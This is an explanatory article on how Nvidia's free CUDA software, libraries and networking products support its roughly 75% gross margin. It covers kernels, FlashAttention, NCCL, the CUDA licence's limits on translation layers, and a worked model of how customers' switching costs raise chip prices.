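# Nvidia's software ecosystem, platform lock-in and profit margins in AI infrastructure

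## Nvidia's business and the meaning of its gross margin

Nvidia is an American company that designs chips and computer systems, and its main business is now selling them to companies that train and run AI models. It started in California in 1993 and first became known for its video game graphics chips. It also writes a lot of software for its chips and gives most of it away. In its most recent quarter, Nvidia's gross margin was about 75%, meaning it kept about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for the goods it sold. The free software can support such a margin by making the chips more useful or by making it expensive for customers to switch to another company's chips. Both effects let Nvidia charge more, but customers benefit only when the chips become more useful.

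### What an accelerator does

An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted to run the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns gives about 16.8 million results. Each result is a sum of 4,096 products and does not depend on the others, so a machine with enough circuits can compute many of them at once. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has relatively few cores, each good at running long and varied sequences of instructions. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of simpler cores. Engineers first designed GPUs to compute the colours of pixels on a screen, which also requires millions of small, independent calculations. Google's TPU, another accelerator, does the same arithmetic as an AI GPU but was not developed from graphics chips.

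A program on the CPU copies data into the GPU's memory and starts a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU and performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The GPU's cores execute the kernel in parallel, and the results go back to the CPU or on to the next kernel. Few AI developers write kernels themselves. Most describe a model in a software framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which finds or generates the kernels that the model needs.

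CUDA is Nvidia's proprietary platform for programming its GPUs. It consists of extensions to ordinary programming languages, a compiler that translates code for the GPU, a driver that sends work to the GPU, and libraries of ready-made kernels. Nvidia charges nothing for CUDA and supports it only on its own GPUs.

### What Nvidia makes and who buys it

Large customers now usually buy whole systems rather than single chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, launched in 2024, comes as a liquid-cooled system with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and its successor, Vera Rubin, has just begun to ship. Nvidia designs the GPUs, the CPUs, the switches and network adapters that connect them, and the software that runs on the system.

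Nvidia outsources its manufacturing. *Business*, the opening chapter of its annual filing with the US securities regulator, lists the main suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung produce the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) assemble and test the finished products. Most of Nvidia's physical production costs are therefore payments to suppliers, which include the suppliers' own profit. Of Nvidia's about 42,000 employees in January 2026, 31,000 worked in research and development.

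In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia received $60.1 billion of its revenue from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Another $47.5 billion came from other data-centre customers: industrial companies, enterprises, and specialised AI clouds that rent out accelerators, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Chips for use outside data centres, once the whole business, brought in $8.2 billion. These figures come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

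About half of Nvidia's revenue comes from a handful of very large companies. Several of them also design their own accelerators, and Nvidia lists Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft among its competitors. These large companies have more money and engineers to switch suppliers than a hospital or a start-up has, and any explanation of lock-in must apply to both kinds of customer. Nvidia's accounts give only a rough idea of how much it depends on single buyers. In fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, one direct customer supplied 22% of revenue and another 14%. But direct customers include server makers and distributors that resell the equipment, so those shares do not show who ends up using the chips.

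### How CUDA began

CUDA grew out of Brook, a programming language that Ian Buck developed in the early 2000s, as a doctoral student at Stanford University, for using GPUs on problems other than graphics. Until then, scientists who wanted to run calculations on a GPU had to write them as graphics operations, which required a good knowledge of graphics programming. Nvidia hired Buck in 2004 and paired him with John Nickolls, its director of architecture for GPU computing, to turn Brook into CUDA. Nvidia introduced the platform in 2006 and released the first public development kit in February 2007.

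From that generation of chips onward, Nvidia made every GPU able to run CUDA, including the GeForce cards it sold to gamers, almost none of whom had any use for it. Programmers have little reason to write software for a specialised machine that few people own, and few people buy such a machine if it has no software. The gaming cards avoided this problem because gamers bought them for other reasons, and a student could then write and run CUDA programs on a card already in the computer. A common design also let Nvidia use one research budget for games, professional graphics and scientific computing.

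In its latest annual report, Nvidia (2026) describes the result as a "flywheel" in which developers create new algorithms, the algorithms open new markets, the markets increase the number of CUDA-capable machines in use, and the larger number of machines attracts more developers. Economists call this an indirect network effect, in which a platform becomes more valuable to each user because more users attract more compatible software. Nvidia wrote this description for its shareholders twenty years after introducing CUDA, and it makes the strategy look more foresighted than it could have been. In 2006 the likely customers were scientists and engineers with heavy calculations to run, and Nvidia could not have known that neural networks would become the most valuable use of its chips.

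Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, arrived on CUDA in 2012, when AlexNet won ImageNet, a competition in recognising the contents of photographs. Its makers at the University of Toronto had trained the network on two GeForce cards, and other researchers copied both the method and the hardware. By 2015 Nvidia was directing more and more of its CUDA work towards machine learning, and in 2017 it introduced its first GPU with Tensor Cores, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication. Nvidia therefore adapted its chips to AI only after AI researchers had adopted CUDA. It now counts more than 7.5 million developers who use CUDA and its other tools, but they work in fields as varied as film effects and weather forecasting, and the figure doesn't show how many write AI kernels.

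### From revenue to operating income

Gross margin is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, as a share of revenue. Operating margin also deducts the expenses of running the company, chiefly research, sales and administration. For the October 2026 quarter, the third of its fiscal 2027, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8%, operating expenses of $9.2 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion. The remaining lines are calculated from these figures, with small differences from rounding.

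| Quarter ended 25 October 2026 | $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 115.8 | 100% |
| Cost of the goods sold | 29.2 | 25.2% |
| Gross profit | 86.6 | 74.8% |
| Operating expenses | 9.2 | 7.9% |
| Operating income | 77.5 | 66.9% |

Nvidia sold its products for about four times their cost and kept two-thirds of its revenue after also paying for research and overheads. The company expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the following quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026).

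Nvidia's cost of revenue is mostly the cost of making and delivering hardware, including wafers, packaging, testing, circuit boards, memory, tariffs, shipping and warranties. It also includes write-downs of unsold stock, which can change the gross margin for reasons unrelated to pricing power. In early 2025, for example, new US export rules left Nvidia with chips designed for China that it could no longer sell there, and it took a $4.5 billion charge.

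### Where the cost of free software appears

The cost line largely omits the work of writing software. Deloitte's *ASC 985 Software* explains that one US accounting standard covers the software a company markets, whether the company sells it by itself or as part of another product. CUDA is sold as part of another product, since Nvidia delivers it as an integral part of its computing platform. Under the standard, according to Deloitte's *Accounting for Costs Incurred in the Application of Agile Software Development*, the developer must immediately charge to research and development everything it spends before technological feasibility, the point at which it has established that the product can work as designed. Research and development is an operating expense, which is subtracted after gross profit, so paying an engineer to spend a year speeding up a CUDA library has almost no effect on the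 gross margin of the chips that the library helps to sell.

Nvidia's cost of goods probably includes a little software cost. Nvidia lists the amortisation of technology acquired with other companies, and the costs of service arrangements, under that line. These items do not change the general picture.

In fiscal 2026 Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research and development, or 8.6% of revenue. It does not split that sum between hardware and software. The closest it comes is stating in its annual report that more than half of its engineers work on software. Headcount is an imperfect guide to spending, because the research budget also covers prototype chips and the fast-growing cost of computing capacity, and because some of those engineers work on products that Nvidia does sell, or on software for cars and games.

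Still, the figures put a limit on the distortion. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) gives research spending of $6.3 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2026, against revenue of $81.6 billion and a gross margin of 74.9%. If half of the research spending went on software and Nvidia had to count that half as a cost of goods, the gross margin would have been about 71%. Counting the whole research budget, including chip design, would have lowered it to about 67%. Nvidia's spending on free software is therefore large in absolute terms but small relative to revenue from the hardware it accompanies.

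The cost of developing software also does not rise with each sale, because another copy of a library costs almost nothing, while every additional GPU needs its own wafer area and memory. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, Nvidia's revenue grew about three and a half times while its research spending roughly doubled. From its founding to January 2026, the company spent $76.7 billion on all research, slightly less than its operating income in the October 2026 quarter alone. The comparison ignores inflation, and it would have looked very different when CUDA had few paying users. Still, it means that the present margin depends little on how accountants classify the cost of software. The larger uncertainty is how much more customers pay for the hardware because the software exists.

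### Three ways to earn from software

Nvidia can collect that money through the price of the hardware. A customer pays nothing for CUDA but may pay more for a GPU that comes with it. The software is a complement, a product that raises the value of another when people use the two together. Nvidia's accounts don't show this income separately. When one contract covers several products, Nvidia divides the total among them in proportion to their separate prices. CUDA has no separate price, so whatever it adds to a sale stays in hardware revenue.

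Nvidia also makes money from software in a more conventional way, by selling licences. It sells NVIDIA AI Enterprise, a suite of tools for companies that build and run AI applications, and vGPU, which lets several virtual desktops or workstations share a GPU. Customers pay for this software separately and can buy the chips without it.

Nvidia also sells computing as a service with its software already installed, through GeForce NOW for games and DGX Cloud for AI. Other companies own much of the capacity. In late 2025, Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* reported $26 billion in cloud agreements to support both DGX Cloud and the company's own research. This is the amount Nvidia has committed to pay, so it doesn't show how much customers pay Nvidia for these services.

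To separate these sources of margin, it helps to imagine Nvidia selling the same chips in a world where equally good software ran on every maker's accelerators. This is more useful than imagining the chips with no software, because a GPU without software cannot run anything and would be worth almost nothing. With equally good software everywhere, customers would still pay for speed and energy efficiency. In a shortage they would also pay a scarcity rent, the profit a seller earns because supply cannot meet demand, regardless of its software. Nvidia would lose the part of the price that customers pay because its software is better than a rival's, and the part they pay because leaving would cost them too much.

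Gross margin is a fairly insensitive measure of that loss. At the costs and sales volumes of the October 2026 quarter, a 20% price cut would have lowered gross margin only from 74.8% to about 68%, but it would have reduced operating income by 30%. Halving prices would have reduced operating income by three-quarters and still left a gross margin of almost 50%, higher than many manufacturers ever reach. Gross margin can therefore fall modestly when prices fall a lot, and a margin that stays high is weak evidence that the software premium is small.

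## How software and networking tie programs to Nvidia's chips

A customer who leaves Nvidia has to do without CUDA, and how hard that is depends on how the customer's programs use it. Most developers rely on a framework for kernels, so their programs reach CUDA indirectly, through several layers of other software. Some of these layers are open source and already run on other companies' chips, but a rival has to write its own version of the rest.

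### From a line of Python to the chip

In PyTorch, a developer can multiply two matrices by writing `a @ b`. PyTorch passes the request to its dispatcher, which works like a table with operations down one side and types of hardware along the top. Each filled cell points to code that performs that operation on that hardware. If the matrices are in an Nvidia GPU's memory, the dispatcher selects the CUDA version. During training, PyTorch also records the operation so that it can later calculate how to adjust the model's parameters.

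The CUDA version leaves almost all the arithmetic to cuBLAS, Nvidia's linear algebra library. cuBLAS has many kernels for matrix multiplication, each suited to particular number formats, matrix shapes and generations of GPU. It picks one, and the CUDA driver adds it to the GPU's queue of work. For other common operations, such as convolutions, PyTorch can call a related library, cuDNN. Nvidia distributes both libraries as machine code, without the source.

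Nvidia compiled these kernels before it released the libraries, so no compiler runs during the multiplication. New kernels must be compiled, whether an engineer writes them in CUDA C++ or PyTorch generates them to combine several operations. A compiler such as Nvidia's nvcc translates each kernel into PTX, an intermediate code that looks like machine instructions but is not specific to one GPU. Another program, ptxas, turns the PTX into machine code for one generation of chips. The driver contains a similar translator, so it can turn the PTX in an old program into machine code for a GPU that did not exist when the developer compiled the program.

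| Layer | Open or proprietary | What a rival chip needs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and its dispatcher | Open source | Code for each operation on the new chip |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Proprietary | Equivalent libraries, tuned for the new chip |
| CUDA C++ and its compiler | nvcc is proprietary, but the open-source compiler Clang also accepts CUDA C++ | A compiler for the language in which developers write kernels |
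| PTX and ptxas | Public specification, proprietary translator | Its own translator to machine code |
| Driver | Partly open source on Linux since 2022, otherwise proprietary | Its own driver |

Open-source compilers can translate a kernel into PTX. Nvidia controls nearly everything below PTX and publishes little about its GPUs' machine code.

A rival can therefore support PyTorch, rather than replace it, by filling in the dispatcher's column for its own chip. This is a large job because PyTorch has more than 2,000 operators. PyTorch's developers have made it smaller by defining a core set of about 250 operators from which a compiler can build the others. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, has also made its version of PyTorch accept the device name "cuda", so many scripts written for Nvidia's chips run on AMD's without changes.

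### Why kernels matter more than the language

CUDA C++ is C++ with a small number of additions for starting kernels, organising threads and managing the GPU's memory. An engineer can swap most of these for another maker's equivalents almost word for word, and AMD supplies tools that automate this. The translated program may give correct results but run slowly, because a fast kernel relies on details of the chip it was written for.

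The 4,096-row multiplication shows how much those details matter. It takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, can do about 990 trillion of them per second with 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. A naive kernel that fetched both numbers from the GPU's main memory for every product would move about 275 gigabytes. At the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, that would take 82 milliseconds, almost 600 times as long as the arithmetic.

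Fast kernels avoid this by copying square tiles of both matrices into small memories beside the processing cores and reusing each number many times. With tiles of 128 by 128, the traffic falls to about 2.1 gigabytes, and a cache shared by the whole GPU handles much of the rest. The best tile size depends on how much memory sits beside the cores, which shapes the chip's matrix instructions accept, and how the chip groups its threads. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's main data-centre GPUs in groups of 64, so a kernel that fits one chip well may waste much of the other's capacity.

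Nvidia's engineers have done this tuning for a huge number of shapes and formats, and PyTorch users benefit from it without seeing a kernel. For these users, the libraries mostly make the chip better. If a rival's library has an equally fast kernel for the same operation, they lose nothing by giving up cuBLAS. But a company with its own CUDA kernels has to pay to rewrite and test them, even if the rival's libraries are excellent.

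Some companies also write code at a lower level than CUDA C++. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, trained its V3 model in 2024, it used customised PTX instructions in the code that moved data between GPUs. Code like this gets more performance out of an Nvidia GPU but cannot be used on other makers' chips.

### FlashAttention and the cost of a new generation

FlashAttention is a public and very widely used example of a tuned kernel. It speeds up attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token (a word or part of a word) to the others in a text. Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, and colleagues outside Nvidia published the original version in 2022.

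For a text of N tokens, attention calculates an N-by-N table of scores, turns each row into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average a set of vectors called values. With 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, and a model makes many such tables. The A100, Nvidia's leading GPU when Dao began this work, has about 20 megabytes of fast memory beside its cores, divided into 108 pieces. The table doesn't fit, so older programs wrote the scores to main memory, read them back to calculate the weights, then wrote the weights out and read those back too. At the A100's speeds, these four trips take about 0.35 milliseconds per table, while the matrix arithmetic takes about 0.11 milliseconds with vectors of length 128.

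FlashAttention never stores the table. It loads a block of the inputs into the fast memory, calculates the scores for that block, adds their contribution to a running result and throws them away. The difficulty is that the weights in a row depend on every score in the row, including those the kernel has not reached. FlashAttention solves this by keeping three quantities for each token: the largest score so far, *m*; the sum of the exponentials of the scores, *l*; and the weighted sum of the values, *o*. When a new block arrives with scores *s*ⱼ and values *v*ⱼ, the kernel updates all three:

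- *m*′ = max(*m*, largest *s*ⱼ)
- *l*′ = e^(*m*−*m*′) · *l* + Σ e^(*s*ⱼ−*m*′)
- *o*′ = e^(*m*−*m*′) · *o* + Σ e^(*s*ⱼ−*m*′) · *v*ⱼ

After the last block, *o* divided by *l* equals the result the full table would have given, apart from rounding. FlashAttention does slightly more arithmetic than the older method but makes far fewer transfers to and from main memory. Dao and colleagues used it to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, up to three times as fast.

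Nvidia doesn't own any of this mathematics, which works on any chip with a small fast memory and a large slow one. The code is much less portable, even from one Nvidia GPU to the next. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, computing speed grows about elevenfold in five years and bandwidth less than threefold, so a kernel that kept an older chip's cores busy will leave a newer chip's cores waiting for data.

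Nvidia also changes the circuits from one generation to the next. The first Tensor Cores multiplied four-by-four matrices. Later generations took larger matrices and additional number formats, down to four bits, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. In 2022, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, added a unit that copies data between memories while the cores do other work. A kernel written before 2022 has no instructions for that unit, so it doesn't benefit from it.

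FlashAttention-2, which Dao wrote with the A100 in mind, used only about 35% of the H100's peak computing speed. In July 2024, about two years after Nvidia introduced the H100, Dao and colleagues, some of them Nvidia employees, released FlashAttention-3. It fetches the next block and calculates exponentials while the Tensor Cores multiply the current one, and it reached about 75% of the peak. Nvidia's Blackwell generation doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not of exponentials, which became a bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 gets around this partly by calculating some exponentials on circuits meant for ordinary arithmetic.

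Retuning both strengthens and weakens a customer's ties to Nvidia. Outside researchers tend to optimise first for the chips that most of them use, so an indirect network effect applies even to individual kernels: Nvidia's customers receive many improvements before anyone else, and Nvidia pays for only some of the work. But a company that must rewrite its most important kernels every two years anyway gives up less by rewriting them for another maker's chip, because the old code was about to lose much of its value. To reduce the burden of retuning on its own platform, Nvidia introduced CUDA Tile in December 2025. It lets programmers describe operations on whole tiles and leaves the chip-specific details to the compiler. If it works well, moving to the next Nvidia GPU will take less work, while moving to a rival's will take about as much as before.

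### From one chip to a rack

Large models don't fit on one GPU and would take far too long to train on one, so developers divide the work among many GPUs, which have to exchange results constantly. PyTorch programs on Nvidia's GPUs normally exchange them through NCCL, the Nvidia Collective Communications Library.

One of its main operations, all-reduce, adds up numbers from every GPU and gives each GPU the total. In a simple form of training, every GPU holds a copy of the model, processes different examples and calculates its own adjustment to each parameter. All-reduce combines the adjustments. If *n* GPUs form a ring and each holds *S* bytes of adjustments, every GPU sends 2(*n*−1)/*n* × *S* bytes to its neighbour. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 16-bit adjustments, *S* is 140 gigabytes, so each GPU in a ring of 72 sends about 276 gigabytes at every training step.

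The time this takes depends on which connection carries the data. NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between GPUs, carries about 1.8 terabytes per second in each direction for every GPU in the Vera Rubin generation. The network adapters that link a rack to the rest of the data centre carry about 0.2 terabytes per second per GPU. Under ideal conditions the exchange would take 0.15 seconds over NVLink and 1.4 seconds over the adapters. Real training programs divide models in more complicated ways and run other calculations during part of the delay, but their developers still try to keep the heaviest traffic on NVLink.

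When a program starts, NCCL detects which GPUs are connected by NVLink and which only by the network, and chooses routes accordingly. It can also use SHARP, a feature of Nvidia's NVLink and InfiniBand switches that adds up the GPUs' numbers in the switches. Each GPU then sends its numbers once and receives the total, which roughly halves the data it sends. Nvidia designs the library and the switches together, so once NCCL supports a new switch feature, existing programs can run faster with the same all-reduce calls.

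NCCL is open source. AMD built its communication library from NCCL's code and kept the same commands, so switching libraries in a PyTorch program is fairly easy. The hardware that NCCL uses so well is harder for rivals to replace. Until recently NVLink connected only Nvidia's processors and a few partners' CPUs. In 2025 Nvidia began licensing it more widely through NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies attach their own CPUs or accelerators to Nvidia's equipment. AMD and several hyperscalers support an open alternative, UALink, whose first full specification appeared in 2025.

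### InfiniBand, Ethernet and networking revenue

Between racks, buyers have more choice. InfiniBand, a fast network that began in supercomputing, is an industry standard, but Nvidia now supplies nearly all the equipment. It acquired the technology when it bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020, a purchase that competition authorities are still examining. Ethernet, the ordinary network of offices and data centres, has many suppliers. Many supercomputing laboratories may still prefer InfiniBand, according to Morgan (2026) in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, but Ethernet has become a serious option for AI.

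In 2024, Meta tested both options by building two clusters of 24,576 H100 GPUs each, one connected with Nvidia's InfiniBand and the other with Ethernet. The Ethernet cluster used switches from Arista and others that Meta designed. Meta reported that, after tuning, both clusters ran large AI workloads without network bottlenecks, and it trained the largest Llama 3 model on the Ethernet cluster. Few companies have Meta's network engineers, so a smaller buyer might not get the same result. But the test shows that a customer can use Nvidia's GPUs and NCCL at very large scale without buying Nvidia's switches.

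Nvidia has responded by selling Ethernet as well. Its Spectrum-X line combines switches, network adapters and cables for large groups of GPUs. In the first quarter of 2026 Nvidia overtook Arista, Cisco and other long-time specialists to become the largest seller of data-centre Ethernet switches for the first time, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches* (Liang, 2026). Its sales of these switches almost tripled in a year to $2.1 billion, or 21.5% of the market, according to 龙's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *英伟达AI版图再扩张！数据中心以太网交换机收入暴增193%，悄然登顶全球第一*.

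龙 takes this as a sign of lock-in, since customers who buy Nvidia's GPUs end up buying its network too. IDC credits the joint design of GPU and network, which would mean that customers are paying for a better product. Sales figures alone cannot show which explanation is right. Other companies still took almost four-fifths of the revenue, though much of the equipment they sold has nothing to do with AI.

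Ethernet switches are only part of Nvidia's networking business. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, networking brought in $8.19 billion, 162% more than a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. That was 16% of data-centre revenue. A year later Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. If networking's share stayed the same, it brought in about $17 billion, though the true figure could be well above or below that.

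Nvidia's networking revenue includes the NVLink equipment inside its racks, as well as InfiniBand, adapters and cables. Ethernet switches brought in only $2.1 billion in early 2026, so most of that revenue probably came from these other products. Customers can fairly easily replace an Ethernet switch with another company's, but not the NVLink switches in a rack, which come with the GPUs.

### Choosing a whole system

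In the Vera Rubin NVL72, as in the Blackwell system before it, NVLink joins all 72 GPUs, so software can treat the rack almost as one very large accelerator. This suits recent language models built from many "experts", in which each token goes to only a few of them, because the experts can sit on different GPUs and still exchange data quickly. Nvidia also extends the design beyond the rack, describing its Spectrum-6 Ethernet switches as part of the Vera Rubin platform.

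Customers adopted the system quickly. It brought in $20 billion, or about 17% of Nvidia's revenue, in its first quarter on sale, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius.

Buyers of complete systems compare more than GPU speed. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, argues that networking, memory, power, cooling and software increasingly determine how much useful work an installation does. An operator whose GPUs do useful work 40% of the time needs 25% more of them than one who achieves 50%, so it is risky to save money on the network. In the October 2025 quarter, Nvidia's customers spent about 19 cents on networking for every dollar they spent on computing. If a buyer with the same mix could get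 the networking 30% cheaper elsewhere, it would save about 5% of the total bill, but it would lose all of that saving if the cheaper network slowed the GPUs by 5%.

Installation time has a similar effect. Hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous Grace Blackwell system needed, according to technology analyst Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. A system worth billions of dollars earns nothing while engineers are connecting it. Kerravala concludes that Nvidia's protection against competitors has always come from the systems, software and supply chain around its chips rather than from the chips. Fast installation supports part of that view because it makes the system more valuable, but it is weaker evidence that customers are locked in. Some of the improvement may also come from practice,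 since the new rack resembles the old one in many respects.

Buyers can still choose to buy only some of the components from Nvidia. It sells boards with eight GPUs that server makers combine with Intel or AMD CPUs and other companies' networks. However, buyers cannot replace some of the GPUs in an NVL72 rack with AMD's. Using chips from different makers in one training run is also difficult, because their communication libraries do not normally work together and the slowest chips hold up the rest. A company can far more easily put a rival's chips in a new, separate cluster and move whole jobs there. The rival then has to offer a complete system, with its own software and fast connections between chips, as Google does with its TPUs.

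### Tools, skills and old programs

Writing a fast kernel takes a lot of measurement. Nvidia's Nsight profilers record how long each kernel runs and show whether the chip's cores are calculating or waiting for data. Nvidia's debugger can stop a kernel and let a programmer inspect one thread among thousands. An engineer who moves to another company's chip has to learn different tools just when programs are most likely to fail in unfamiliar ways.

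Many engineers also learned GPU programming on CUDA. *Programming Massively Parallel Processors*, one of the standard textbooks, teaches the subject through CUDA. David Kirk, Nvidia's former chief scientist, and Wen-mei Hwu of the University of Illinois published the first edition in 2010. Much of this knowledge applies to other chips. For example, someone who knows how to divide a matrix into tiles can do it on another chip after learning that chip's limits. Developers who work only in PyTorch never need these skills, but the engineers who do are few and expensive, and a company that wants to switch has to take some of them away from other work.

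Companies that run models for customers depend on Nvidia partly through TensorRT-LLM, its software for running large language models quickly. TensorRT-LLM supplies tuned kernels and groups requests from different users so that the GPU processes them together. Nvidia publishes the source code, but the software runs only on Nvidia's GPUs. Open-source alternatives such as vLLM do a similar job on several makers' chips. A company can therefore avoid this tie by choosing such an alternative early, even if it plans to buy only Nvidia hardware.

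Nvidia also keeps its customers' old programs working. New drivers run software built for earlier versions of CUDA, and because the driver can translate PTX, a program can run on GPUs released years after it was written. Customers can therefore buy new Nvidia chips without rewriting all their software. This reliability is valuable in itself, and it also widens the gap in effort between staying with Nvidia and switching to another supplier.

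The protection has limits. The CUDA licence allows Nvidia to make changes that break compatibility, and CUDA 13, the current major version, no longer compiles programs for GPUs older than the Turing generation of 2018. The fastest kernels have the least protection, because they use instructions that exist in only one generation. An AI kernel from 2024 may therefore be harder to run on a new GPU than an ordinary scientific program from 2015. For example, FlashAttention-3 uses Hopper matrix instructions that don't work on Blackwell, so PTX cannot make the kernel run there.

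### What the CUDA licence restricts

A business that buys a finished program, such as a hospital with software for analysing scans, usually can't adapt it to another chip because it doesn't have the source code. It can wait for the supplier to support another chip, or look for a translation layer, which is software that runs compiled CUDA programs on different hardware. ZLUDA, an open-source project, does this for AMD's GPUs, but Nvidia's licence terms make using a translation layer legally risky.

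NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence agreement for CUDA 13.3, bars users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling "any portion of the output generated" with the development kit if their purpose is "translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". The output includes compiled programs, which contain PTX or machine code, so the restriction covers code that Nvidia's tools produced from a customer's own source as well as code that Nvidia wrote.

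This clause has been in the licence files that come with CUDA since version 11.6 but was missing from those for 11.4 and 11.5, according to Tom's Hardware, which covered it after a software engineer noticed the wording. Tom's Hardware thought Nvidia was aiming at ZLUDA and at Chinese GPU makers that wanted to run CUDA programs.

Nvidia also licenses the CUDA toolkit for developing applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". Users may not reverse engineer the toolkit or distribute it as a separate product. They can include some libraries in their applications, but a rival cannot copy cuBLAS and adapt it to another chip. Nvidia can also end the licence of anyone who starts or joins legal proceedings against it over the development kit, which gives a company that depends on CUDA a reason to hesitate before suing.

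The clause on translation does not block the most common ways of switching. A company that owns its source code can rewrite it for another chip, or convert it with a tool and compile it with another maker's compiler, because neither requires reverse-engineering the output of Nvidia's tools. A PyTorch user can install a version for different hardware. The restriction matters most to people who have only the compiled program, and to companies that want to offer them a translator.

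It is less clear how far Nvidia could enforce the clause. A licence binds those who accept it, and the maker of a translation layer may never have installed CUDA. European Union law also lets people decompile software, under certain conditions, when they need to make another program work with it, and a contract cannot remove that right. It is uncertain whether a tool like ZLUDA would meet those conditions. A large company may not want to base a product on an unsettled legal question, so the clause can discourage commercial translation layers even if Nvidia never sues anyone.

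## How switching costs raise the price a chip can command

A customer's switching cost is the combined cost of rewriting and testing kernels, retraining engineers and waiting for the results. Comparing what the customer would spend if it stayed with Nvidia and if it left shows how much of a chip's price comes from this switching cost and how much comes from the quality of the chip and its software.

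### The highest price a buyer will pay

Suppose a company that runs its programs on Nvidia's chips needs *Q* new ones. One Nvidia chip does the work of θ rival chips, so the company could buy θ*Q* rival chips instead. Nvidia charges *p*ₙ per chip and the rival charges *p*ᵣ. Each chip of either make costs *c* to run over its lifetime, mainly for electricity, cooling and space. Leaving Nvidia also has a one-time cost of *S*.

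- Cost of staying: *Q*(*p*ₙ + *c*)
- Cost of leaving: θ*Q*(*p*ᵣ + *c*) + *S*

The company stays as long as that costs no more than leaving. Setting the two costs equal and dividing by *Q* gives the highest price it will pay for each Nvidia chip:

*p*ₙ = θ·*p*ᵣ + (θ − 1)·*c* + *S*/*Q*

In this invented example, an Nvidia chip does 1.2 times the work of a rival chip priced at $20,000. Each chip costs $10,000 to run, and switching away from Nvidia costs the buyer $20 million.

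| Part of the highest price, per chip | Buyer of 1,000 chips | Buyer of 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a rival chip | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Extra work the Nvidia chip does | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Share of the switching cost | $20,000 | $100 |
| Total | $46,000 | $26,100 |

The company pays the $6,000 for quality, because each Nvidia chip saves it from buying and running a fifth of a rival chip, which would cost 0.2 × $30,000. It pays the $20,000 or $100 because of lock-in, and gets no extra computing work in return. A new customer with no CUDA code would pay up to $26,000 at either size.

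Software affects both parts. θ rises when Nvidia's engineers speed up a library, and *S* rises when a customer writes its own kernels in CUDA. Rivals can lower θ with better libraries for their own chips and lower *S* with better conversion tools. θ also includes the circuits' contribution. If the circuits alone would make θ equal to 1.1, half of the $6,000 would come from hardware and half from software.

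Lock-in can support a high price even for an inferior chip. If the Nvidia chip did 90% as much work as the rival's, a new customer would pay at most $17,000 for it. The established buyer of 1,000 chips would still pay up to $37,000 per chip, almost twice the rival's price.

These are upper limits, and the actual price also depends on bargaining and on how well Nvidia can estimate a customer's switching cost. A supplier can also exploit lock-in without raising its price, for example through slow support or poor terms. Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this for companies that buy AI systems in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. In their model, a customer that can't easily leave gains less from checking its supplier's work, so it checks less, and the supplier then does less to prevent harm.

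### Why lock-in weighs more on small buyers

In the example, the small buyer's switching cost per chip is 200 times the large buyer's because it spreads the same $20 million over 1,000 chips instead of 200,000. A large company usually has more code to move, but its switching cost would have to reach $4 billion to match the small buyer's $20,000 per chip. The amount of code doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of chips, since one well-written kernel can run on 200,000 chips as easily as on 1,000.

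The switching cost per chip depends on a buyer's software as well as its size. A start-up that uses only PyTorch might spend $200,000 to move 1,000 chips' worth of work, or $200 per chip. A large company with hundreds of small, unrelated CUDA programs might find most of them too expensive to move, but it can leave those on Nvidia's chips and move one model that occupies 50,000 chips. The formula therefore works best when applied to one job at a time.

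Older markets provide some evidence. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the theory, cites an estimate by Kim and colleagues that changing banks cost Norwegian borrowers about 4% of their loan, and probably more for small customers. It also cites Greenstein's finding that US government agencies in the 1970s tended to buy mainframe computers from their existing supplier, even after he allowed for other reasons to prefer it. Farrell and Klemperer warn that these studies assume buyers ignore the future effects of their choices, which does not describe hyperscalers well.

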